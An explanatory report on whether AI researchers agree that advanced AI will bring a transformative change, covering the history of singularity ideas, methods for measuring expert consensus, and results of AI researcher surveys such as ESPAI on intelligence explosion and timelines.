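# Do researchers agree that advanced AI will bring a transition of unimaginable scale? What surveys and expert views show

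## What exactly is claimed, and who has claimed it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing concerned with making machines do things people do with their minds, such as using language, proving theorems, writing programs and making plans. Since the 1950s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and writers have argued that technological progress, especially in AI, is leading to a change far greater than any in recorded history. They have called this change the singularity, the intelligence explosion or, more soberly, transformative AI. People who repeat the idea often add that researchers agree about it.

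The transition claim, as this report calls it, is that researchers agree technological progress will bring a change of unimaginable scale. It makes one assertion about the future and another about what researchers believe, and either could be true without the other. There is plenty of evidence that AI is advancing quickly, but that evidence does not settle what researchers think.

### Four readings of one sentence

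"Unimaginable scale" is not a quantity, and people who use such words mean at least four different things:

- The weak reading: AI will matter about as much as electricity did.
- The middle reading: AI will matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more.
- The strong reading: AI will make technological progress, or economic growth, many times faster than it is now.
- The strongest reading: people cannot picture the results with the concepts they have at present.

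In everyday use, "transformative" can refer to either the weak reading or the middle one. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) proposed a scale to make the term clearer. Narrowly transformative AI could bring practically irreversible change to one domain, such as warfare or education. At the next level, the change would reach most important aspects of life, as it did with electricity and the internal combustion engine. Only change at the top level would be comparable to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. All the definitions concern potential, so a researcher who places AI at the top level is claiming that it could have such effects, not that it will. Millions of people watched and understood as electricity transformed homes, factories and cities, so comparing AI to electricity does not amount to claiming that the change will be unimaginable.

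The strong reading concerns speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, describes a century of technological progress in less than a decade. It estimates that human research effort, meaning the number of researchers times their productivity, grows by about 4% a year, while the number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold. The number of AI systems grows this fast because each year running one becomes about ten times cheaper and the amount of hardware for running them grows about 2.5-fold. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI's contribution is small. But if AI one day contributes as much as all human researchers together, and each contribution counts as one unit, then a year later humans supply 1.04 units and AI supplies 25, so total effort has risen from 2 to about 26.

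That conclusion holds only if AI can substitute for human researchers, growth continues past that point, and research effort turns into results without too much loss. The paper acknowledges some of this loss. It predicts that mathematics and computer science will speed up more than drug development or particle physics, where slow and expensive experiments limit progress.

The paper illustrates such a decade by replaying the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times their real speed. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925, the first footprints on the moon come in mid-1929, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. A reader today can picture every event in that decade, but a reader in 1925 could not have, even if the events had taken the usual hundred years. The speed of change is a separate matter from whether anyone can picture it beforehand, so the strongest reading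 makes a different claim from the strong one, rather than a larger version of the same claim.

### Conditions, dates and definitions

Any of the four readings can be an unconditional forecast or depend on a condition, usually that machines have first reached human level. Surveys of AI researchers often define that condition as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The more common term in public debate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most mental work. AGI has no standard definition and each survey uses its own, so two forecasts of "AGI" may concern quite different machines.

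An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that years of progress take months or less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, gave their interviewees a stricter definition, in which the process sustains itself without humans after some point. Explosive growth means world output growing many times faster than today, often defined as 30% a year or more. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% a year, roughly the present pace, but at 30% it doubles in under three years and is almost fourteen times as large after a decade. AI could improve itself very quickly without causing explosive growth if construction, testing and regulation kept their usual pace.

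A forecast can change a good deal when it is conditional on HLMI existing. For example, a researcher might give HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2060, and explosive growth an 80% chance of following almost immediately once it does. Their forecast for explosive growth by about 2060 would then be 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, plus any probability they give to explosive growth without HLMI. Newspapers quoting the researcher's own forecasts could report that they think explosive growth is likely or unlikely, depending on whether they used the conditional forecast or the overall one.

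Whether people agree with the claim also depends on whether it includes a date. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, argued in *The "most important century" blog post series*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could carry humanity into a deeply unfamiliar future before 2100. He also described a "conservative" opponent, who grants that humanity will one day have the technology to settle the galaxy but expects it to take 500 years, or even 100,000. A claim without a date would put the two on the same side, because they agree about the size of the change. But they disagree about when it will come, which is what a government or a voter would want to know.

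Someone can also accept the weaker readings of the claim and reject the stronger ones. Field and colleagues name the AI researcher François Chollet among critics who hold that limits on self-improvement, or diminishing returns from it, rule out a rapid leap to systems beyond human understanding. A person who fully accepts that objection could still rank AI with the Industrial Revolution.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

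The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, one of the leading mathematicians of the century, about how technology and ways of living kept changing faster, as if "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. The account is a one-sentence paraphrase of an undated conversation, published after von Neumann's death, and it does not mention thinking machines. Ulam also noted that most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics leading to the Second World War and about the war itself were right, but that the calamity he then considered extremely likely did not happen.

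Von Neumann described a different worry in his 1955 essay for the magazine Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology*. He wrote of a "rapidly maturing crisis" and traced it to a world that had become too small and too badly organized for its technology. Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, tied the change to machine intelligence. In a 1951 passage that Muehlhauser (2012) reprints in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, he wrote that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control.

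The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for such a transition. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations also quotes him as saying that the explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way," which is very close to the modern claim.

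Good called it unquestionable that an intelligence explosion would follow from an ultraintelligent machine, but only more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. No one did, so his forecast failed and his claim about the explosion went untested.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He compared the coming change with the rise of human life on Earth and said that present models would fail beyond it. He named several ways it could happen: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, people joined closely to computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. If it did not happen, he wrote, engineers would prove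 unable to automate increasingly complex design work, hardware would stop improving, and the world would be left with very powerful machines that never woke up. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, stood by the same dates, the later of which is about four years away.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, brought the idea to a mass readership. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the singularity as a future period when rapid, deep technological change irreversibly transforms human life. He based his case on measured trends, estimating that the rate of fundamental innovation doubles every decade. At that rate, the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He expected growth to look vertical to people living through it but to remain finite and continuous. Although he found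 it hard to see past the singularity, he thought people could make meaningful statements about life afterward.

Kurzweil also printed Ulam's paraphrase as if it were von Neumann's own words, and drew from it the thesis that human progress is exponential, which Ulam's sentence does not contain. Vinge had been more careful, crediting the words to Ulam and saying that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds. The usual list of ancestors, from von Neumann through Good and Vinge to Kurzweil, therefore does not show that four people reached the same prediction.

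In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted talk of the singularity into three schools, which he called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. The bold form of the accelerating-change view holds that technology follows curves smooth enough to predict, while the event-horizon view holds that prediction breaks down. Kurzweil belongs to the first school and Vinge to the second, so citing both in support of a single claim overlooks this difference. People have since used the word even more loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the singularity was under way and described it as a single exponential without any decisive tipping point, which is very different from what Vinge meant.

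### "Many leading researchers" and "researchers agree"

Neither Vinge nor Kurzweil claimed to speak for a scientific consensus. Kurzweil complained that nearly everyone he met assumed progress would continue at its current rate, and that many scientists and engineers suffered from "scientist's pessimism". Vinge did report some agreement at an August 1992 workshop on building a thinking machine, held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist in something other than living tissue. Most also thought that hardware would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, though a minority conjectured that computers might be as much as ten orders of magnitude (ten billion times) short. This was not agreement on a singularity, and a workshop on that topic would not have drawn many people who thought building a thinking machine was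 hopeless.

Recent writing makes bolder claims. Field and colleagues' 2026 paper opens by stating that many leading AI researchers expect AI to exceed the impact of all previous technological revolutions. Its evidence is interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers they invited. The opening claim is at the upper end of the middle reading, and the paper bases it on the feedback loop from the strong reading. A page later, the introduction says that many researchers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and that AI researchers remain divided on whether one is possible. These statements are compatible because AI research employs many thousands of people, so a few hundred on either side count as "many".

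In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He wrote in the outline of the Cold Takes series that his claims "neither contradict a particular expert consensus, nor are supported by one", even though his probabilities were close to those in a survey of AI researchers, and machine learning researchers, neuroscientists and economists had reviewed several of the technical reports behind them. He saw signs that the surveyed researchers had not thought hard about the question, and he would not have relied on them alone in any case. He compared asking only the builders of AI when it will transform the world to asking solar or oil companies to forecast the climate.

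Karnofsky's deeper reason was that the subject had no established field of experts. Climate change has specialists who criticize one another's work and have converged on the need to act. He could find no job or credential that made a person an expert on when transformative AI would arrive, since the question spans computer science, neuroscience, economics and history. He thought people should take the hypothesis seriously despite the lack of an expert consensus, because waiting decades for a field to form could mean waiting too long.

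A list of names can prove that many leading researchers expect a vast change, but showing that researchers agree one is coming requires a defined group, one clearly worded proposition and a count of those who reject it. Adding more names to the list, or more famous ones, does not provide that count.

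## How can a claim of expert consensus be checked?

Most of the work in checking whether researchers agree comes before anyone counts them. A full test has six steps:

1. Name the group. "AI researchers" could mean everyone who published at certain conferences in certain years, or everyone on the technical staff of certain companies.
2. Find the group's full membership, to establish its size.
3. Invite every member, or draw a sample at random.
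4. Put one clear proposition to all of them in the same words.
5. Report the share who agreed, the share who disagreed and the share who did not answer.
6. Fix beforehand what share will count as consensus.

Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024) tried most of these steps in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*. In June 2023 a group of 30 philosophers and social scientists invited 20,085 scientists to take a "10 second survey" with one statement and a five-point scale of agreement. A coordinator at each institution emailed its scientists, so the team knew how many people it had asked. The weak point is the choice of institutions, since the network covered only those where someone was willing to send the emails. According to Linköping University (2025), the network had grown from 30 institutions to 80 by January 2025, with about 50,000 researchers.

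It is hard to word a single clear proposition. Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, had earlier tried asking whether grass is green, expecting everyone to agree. According to Coda Story, his colleagues argued about whether color belongs to the grass or only to human perception, and the answers were nearly worthless as data. Asking whether AI will bring a change of "unimaginable scale" would lead to the same sort of argument.

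No statistical rule sets the share of agreement that counts as a consensus. In medicine, expert panels often vote on recommendations, and each panel picks its own cut-off. A panel of 33 Italian experts required 66% in *Management of Mild to Moderate Pain from Triage to Discharge* (2026). The panel in *U-CHANGE Project*, on urothelial cancer, required 75%, and the one in *Treatment decision for recurrences in non-small cell lung cancer* required 80%. A recommendation with 70% support would therefore have counted as a consensus in the pain panel but not in either cancer panel. Anyone who picks the cut-off after seeing the answers can decide whether they count as a consensus.

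### How researchers measured the climate consensus

The best-known measurement of expert consensus concerns the claim in climate science that humans are causing recent global warming. In an early count in 2004, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined 928 abstracts of journal papers from 1993 to 2003. She judged that 75% accepted the claim explicitly or implicitly, 25% took no position, and none rejected it. In *Consensus on consensus* (2016), Cook, Oreskes and colleagues count this as 100% agreement among the papers that stated a position.

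John Cook and another group of colleagues had repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013). Volunteers from the climate website Skeptical Science rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 without seeing the authors' names. Normally two people rated each abstract, and if they still disagreed after comparing notes, a third person decided. Of the abstracts, 32.6% endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, 66.4% took no position, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% expressed uncertainty. The famous figure of 97% leaves out the abstracts that took no position. Of those that remained, 3,896 out of 4,014 (97.1%) endorsed the view.

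That percentage counts papers, so a scientist who wrote ten of them counts ten times. Most of the endorsements were also implicit. *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2014) divides them into 2,910 implicit endorsements, 922 explicit ones that gave no number for the human contribution, and only 64 that explicitly named humans as the primary cause. A paper that only assumed greenhouse gas emissions cause warming would count as an implicit endorsement. The percentage also doesn't measure how much warming the authors expected, or how harmful they thought it would be. As a check, the 2013 team emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers. Only 14% replied, but of their papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed human-caused warming.

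The main criticism came from the economist Richard Tol, who objected in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014) that the search terms had left out most of the literature. When he repeated the search in 2013, he found 13,458 papers. Dropping the word "global" from "global climate change" raised the number to 53,359, but he could not tell which way the narrower search had biased the result. Oreskes's count had depended on the same word; Science's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) corrected her stated search term from "climate change" to "global climate change". Tol also estimated that raters had misjudged 6.7% of the abstracts, and that correcting their mistakes would lower the agreement to 91%.

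In their reply, Cook and colleagues traced the 91% to a mistake in Tol's calculation. He had assumed that errors follow the same pattern in every category, so his calculation counted about 300 abstracts with no position as rejections, although the raters had found only 78 rejections in the whole sample. When the team used the pattern of corrections the raters had actually made, the figure stayed at 97%, give or take a point.

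Another of Tol's objections holds up better after the reply. Most of the papers concern the effects of climate change or policies to address it, and an expert on carbon taxes who takes human causation for granted adds no independent evidence for it. In Tol's breakdown, about 99% of the papers on effects and policies endorsed human causation, compared with 93 or 94% of those on methods and past climates. Even so, roughly nine in ten of the most relevant papers agree, and Tol wrote that he had "no doubt" that the literature overwhelmingly supports human causation.

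When surveys question scientists directly, the level of agreement depends on which scientists they ask. In a 2009 survey that Cook and colleagues summarize, 82% of 3,146 Earth scientists agreed that human activity contributes significantly to changing global temperatures. Among the 77 climatologists who were actively publishing on climate, 97% agreed. Other surveys in their review also found that agreement rises with expertise.

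AI has no obvious counterpart to those 77 climatologists because, as Karnofsky pointed out, the subject has no established field of experts. Anyone narrowing the group to its most expert members would first have to decide which kind of expertise matters most.

### Why paper counts do not suit forecasts

Counting papers works for human-caused warming because other research builds on it as an established finding. Researchers stop arguing for such a finding once their colleagues accept it, so a paper that takes no position is weak evidence of doubt. Cook and colleagues give the example of plate tectonics. Nearly all current papers in that field would count as taking no position on the theory, and treating them as dissent would wrongly suggest that geologists have no consensus about it.

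When an AI paper doesn't mention a vast transition, the omission is much harder to interpret. A researcher can publish a better method for recognizing images without assuming anything about how AI will affect civilization by 2060. People who do write about such a transition probably find it plausible enough to study. Tol suspected that researchers who accept human-caused warming are more likely to study its effects, and the literature on AI's long-term future would be an extreme case of this self-selection.

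A count of papers also includes those whose authors have since changed their minds, which matters a good deal if the proposition includes a date. A rater can sort abstracts into "endorses" or "rejects", but a forecaster who gives the event a 30% chance may be doing neither. Evidence about forecasts therefore has to come mainly from asking people.

### Two panels with the same average

Suppose two panels of 100 experts each estimate the probability that, by 2100, AI will have changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Everyone on the first panel says 50%, while on the second, 50 experts say 5% and 50 say 95%. Both panels have a mean estimate of 50%.

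The medians also match, at 50%. With an even number of answers, the median is usually the average of the middle two, which on the divided panel are 5% and 95%. But nobody on that panel believes 50%, and adding one more skeptic or believer would move its median to 5% or 95%.

Researchers can measure agreement separately from the average. *Scientists have favorable opinions on immunity certificates but raise concerns*, which reports a survey of scientists, uses a score that is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when answers split evenly between the two ends of the scale:

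consensus = 1 + Σ pᵢ log₂(1 − |Xᵢ − μ| / range)

Here pᵢ is the share of people who gave the answer Xᵢ, μ is the mean answer, and the range is the distance between the ends of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, everyone on the coin-flip panel is at the mean, so the score is 1 + log₂(1) = 1. Everyone on the divided panel is 45 points from the mean, so the score is 1 + log₂(0.55), or about 0.14. A report that gave only the mean or median would make the two panels look identical.

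What the panels agree on depends on the proposition:

| Proposition | Coin-flip panel: experts who accept it | Divided panel: experts who accept it |
|---|---|---|
| The chance is at least 5% | 100 | 100 |
| The change is more likely than not | 0 | 50 |
| The chance is at least 90% | 0 | 50 |

Everyone on both panels agrees that the change can't be ruled out. A newspaper could truthfully report of either panel that "experts agree AI could transform the world", and many readers would think the experts expect it to. Agreement that something is possible can be a good reason to prepare for it, since people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But the transition claim is that technological progress *will* lead to a vast change, and nobody on the coin-flip panel thinks the change is more likely than not.

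### When agreement is evidence of truth

A consensus that passes all six steps can still be wrong. Whether it gives outsiders a reason to believe the proposition depends on how the experts came to agree. The French mathematician Condorcet described an ideal case in 1785, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out in modern form. Voters choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the probability that the majority is correct then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty.

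If three voters each independently have a 60% chance of being right, the probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, slightly better than one voter alone. With 101 voters, the probability is about 98%.

If each of the 101 voters instead has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority has about a 2% chance. If all 101 copy one person who has a 60% chance of being right, the majority also has a 60% chance, because the extra votes add no information.

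Even experts who never meet or copy each other can lose their independence by relying on the same evidence, methods or concepts. Whatever misleads one of them will tend to mislead the rest. This is a problem for AI forecasts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved toward earlier dates for AGI. They took this agreement across independent methods as strengthening the evidence. It does so somewhat, but the methods are not fully independent, because traders in a prediction market can read the surveys and everyone involved has watched the same AI systems improve.

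Competence is even harder to establish. Sarma and colleagues note that the field lacks forecasts with known outcomes against which to check forecasters' accuracy. Nobody can show that the typical expert has a better than even chance of being right about a transition that has not happened. They also report that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so the disagreement is not simply due to some people being better informed.

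The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, asks when an agreement is best explained by knowledge rather than by luck, a shared bias or a wish to present a united front. He sets three conditions. People must share basic assumptions and standards of evidence, so that they agree on the same thing. The agreement must rest on varied kinds of evidence that seem to support the same conclusion. And the people who agree must be socially diverse, so that no common interest or background accounts for their agreement.

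Miller gives examples of the misleading agreement that these conditions are meant to rule out. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical scientists agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers, when the cause was bacteria. They agreed partly because a prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies earned more from a chronic illness than from a single course of antibiotics. In another case, leading American geneticists hid their disagreements about safe doses when they signed a 1956 report on atomic radiation. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

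Miller also imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, backed by several kinds of study, and then a discovery that the tobacco industry funded them all. Few people would still trust the evidence, even though it would be as varied as before. For AI, the equivalent check is whether people with nothing to gain from AI companies give the same answers as people who work for them. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees with Miller about how much diversity matters in itself, and argues that rigorous methods of assessing evidence can constrain interpretation without diversity.

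Miller discusses an argument by Steve Fuller, another philosopher, that agreement in a poll is "accidental" because respondents may understand the question differently and answer for unrelated reasons. Discussion among the experts could clear up misunderstandings, but it would also make their judgments less independent. Miller's later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, cites Cass Sunstein and Miriam Solomon, who argue that deliberation can push groups to extremes and that it is better to combine judgments people have formed separately. A survey with carefully defined terms keeps some of the benefits of both shared understanding and independence, though respondents may still skim the definitions.

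### How selection changes the answer

Who answers a survey question can affect the result more than any argument they hear. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was about 50% (the 40% to 60% range). In the 2023 round of ESPAI, a survey of authors at leading AI conferences, the median of 1,321 answers to a very similar question was 5%.

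Most of the audience already knew something about the arguments. Of the 89 people who completed the survey both before and after the event, 42 said they had already heard or read a great deal about the arguments or called themselves experts. But all of them had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and the results leave out about half of the roughly 180 people in the room. The event raised the audience's mean estimate by 6 percentage points, from about 51% to 57%. The AI researchers' mean was 16%, so the two groups were already 34 points apart before Soares spoke.

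Selection does not explain the whole gap. Kestin and Soares told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the estimates. They also asked respondents to choose from ranges, while ESPAI asked for a number, and they ran their survey more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably. They list all these differences, but the study cannot separate their effects.

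Public statements involve stronger selection, since only people who agree sign them. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed a sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A list of signers doesn't show how many people saw the statement. If 500 people sign out of 1,000 who saw it, half of them endorsed it, but if 50,000 saw it, only 1% did. The other 49,500 may have disagreed, ignored the request or disliked signing public statements. The open letter that AI company staff signed in July 2026 has the same problem, unless someone finds out how many of their colleagues saw it and declined to sign.

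Asking defined groups whether they agree with the Center for AI Safety's sentence makes it possible to measure the share who do, and Kestin and Soares compare three such results. In a 2023 poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. In the Harvard audience, 93% agreed before the talk. None of these groups represents AI researchers, and agreement with the sentence does not show how likely a person thinks extinction is, since someone who puts the chance at 5% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 95%.

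In climate science, counting signatures on public statements makes expert agreement look weaker than it is. Cook and colleagues review a study of 1,372 people who had signed such statements about climate change. Only 66% of them accepted that humans had caused most of the recent warming, compared with 97% of the 200 who had published the most on climate. Nearly a third of the unconvinced signers had no PhD, and very few had one in a field relevant to climate.

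## What do AI researchers say would follow human-level AI?

Most surveys of AI researchers focus on when machines will match people. A date alone is little evidence for or against the transition claim, because someone who expects human-level machines by 2040 might think that life will then go on much as before, or that it will be unrecognizable two years later. A few surveys include questions about what would follow. The answers are the most direct evidence of what AI researchers think of the strong reading of the claim, that AI would make technological progress many times faster.

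The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey of this kind in 2012 and 2013, and Sarma and colleagues still count it among the major ones. Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups:

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% |
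| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All four groups | 549 | 170 | 31% |

They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave such a machine a 50% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The later definition of HLMI is much stricter, requiring machines to beat human workers at every task.

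Respondents were then asked to assume that human-level AI existed and estimate the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within thirty years. Müller and Bostrom called this level superintelligence. The median estimates were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Respondents from the 100 most-cited authors gave lower medians of 5% and 50%. Attendees of an AGI conference gave 72 of the 170 replies, so the combined figures lean toward people who already took the idea seriously.

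### Four rounds of one survey

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a larger series that recruits more systematically. Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run it since 2016. Her team invites recent conference authors whether or not they have shown interest in the long-term future. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. The second round had 738 respondents in summer 2022, and the third had 2,778 in October 2023.

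*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, reported the third round. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in October 2025, covering 2022 and 2023 together.

AI Impacts published the results of a fourth round, held in 2024, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Even those respondents answered about two years ago, and the 2023 respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so their dates for HLMI reflect opinion at the time. In 2023, for example, respondents predicted that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but it has since solved one, more than twenty years earlier than they forecast.

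Respondents to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had little time to think. The introduction asked for "current best guesses" and estimated that the whole questionnaire would take around 15 minutes.

### Two years or thirty

In one of ESPAI's three questions about what happens after HLMI, respondents choose one of five bands for how likely they think it is that the intelligence explosion argument is "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years.

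The second question asks for the chance that global technological progress speeds up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The third uses the same two periods and concerns AI that is vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answers in the first three rounds were:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Number who answered in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive progress within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% | 298 |
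| Explosive progress within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% | 297 |
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% | 299 |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% | 281 |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years of HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% | 282 |

About 300 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 saw each of these questions, because the team kept the survey short by assigning most questions to a random part of the sample. For a random sample of 300, the usual margin of error on a share near one half is about 6 percentage points, so asking all 2,778 would probably have produced much the same medians. It is harder to tell whether the 2,778 resemble the researchers who never answered.

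Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion to cause rapid acceleration but gave it a substantial probability. The two-year answers fit that conclusion well, because someone who gives an outcome a 20% chance takes it seriously but doesn't expect it to happen.

The thirty-year answers support the transition claim more strongly than this summary suggests. A median of 80% means that at least half of the respondents gave at least an 80% chance of a dramatic speed-up within thirty years of HLMI. They may have expected it to build up slowly, since HLMI is defined by what machines could do, not by what companies and governments use them for. In the first two years after someone shows that machines could do every job, there might be too few chips, robots and power stations for them to do most of the work.

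The answers about the explosion argument are harder to interpret. The argument contains the word "could", so a respondent can accept it and still expect slow progress because of regulation or a shortage of chips. Its premise is that AI already does nearly all research, which a respondent might consider unlikely for a long time. The middle band, 41–60%, is also a natural choice for someone with no firm view.

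*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the full spread for 2016, which the median conceals:

| How likely is the argument to be broadly correct? | Share of respondents in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

In rounded figures, half of the 2016 respondents put the argument at about even or better, and the other half called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The preprint summarizes the results since 2016 as a majority choosing "about even" or higher. That is fair, but for 2016 it would be just as fair to say that 71% chose "about even" or lower, since only 29% thought the argument more likely right than wrong. By any of the cut-offs that medical panels use for consensus, from 66% to 80%, the 2016 respondents had no consensus for or against the argument.

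The medians barely moved between 2016 and 2023, even though AI went from winning at board games to holding conversations in that time. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions were the same in every round, so changes in wording can't explain this. Perhaps researchers have a stable view of how AI would feed back into research, and nothing they saw in those seven years was relevant to it. But people tend to answer in round numbers, and a median of round numbers can stay at 20% while many individuals change their minds. By contrast, expected dates for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the fall of 2023.

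### From a conditional answer to a forecast

All the figures in the first table of medians are conditional on HLMI, so an overall forecast also needs the chance that HLMI arrives. In 2023 the aggregate forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, provided that human scientific activity continues without major disruption. Multiplying that by the 20% chance of explosive progress within two years gives

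0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1,

or about a 10% chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and explosive progress follows within two years, so by 2049 at the latest. The thirty-year answer gives 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, for explosive progress that follows by 2077 at the latest, and an HLMI that arrived after 2047 could add to that.

The multiplication is useful as an illustration, but strictly speaking it is not legitimate. It treats the answers as if they came from one person, when in fact 1,714 people supplied usable forecasts of HLMI and about 300 answered the question on explosive progress. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 10%, 50% and 90%, while a separate three put the chance of explosive progress within two years of HLMI at 5%, 20% and 80%. The medians are 50% and 20%, and their product is 10%. But if everyone had answered both questions, the result would depend on who held which pair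 of views:

| How the views pair up | Each person's own forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% with 5%, 50% with 20%, 90% with 80% | 0.5%, 10%, 72% | 10% |
| 10% with 5%, 50% with 80%, 90% with 20% | 0.5%, 40%, 18% | 18% |
| 10% with 20%, 50% with 5%, 90% with 80% | 2%, 2.5%, 72% | 2.5% |

The same two sets of answers are compatible with a typical forecast of 2.5% or of 18%. Medians also do not reliably add up to 100%. In 2016, ESPAI respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad, and the five medians (20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%) added up to 80%.

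The 50% figure for 2047 is also not a median. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions, and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = (1/n) Σ Fᵢ(t)

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI existing by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Like any average, this date does not show how much respondents agree. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them require judgment. Another analyst could therefore get a different date from the same answers.

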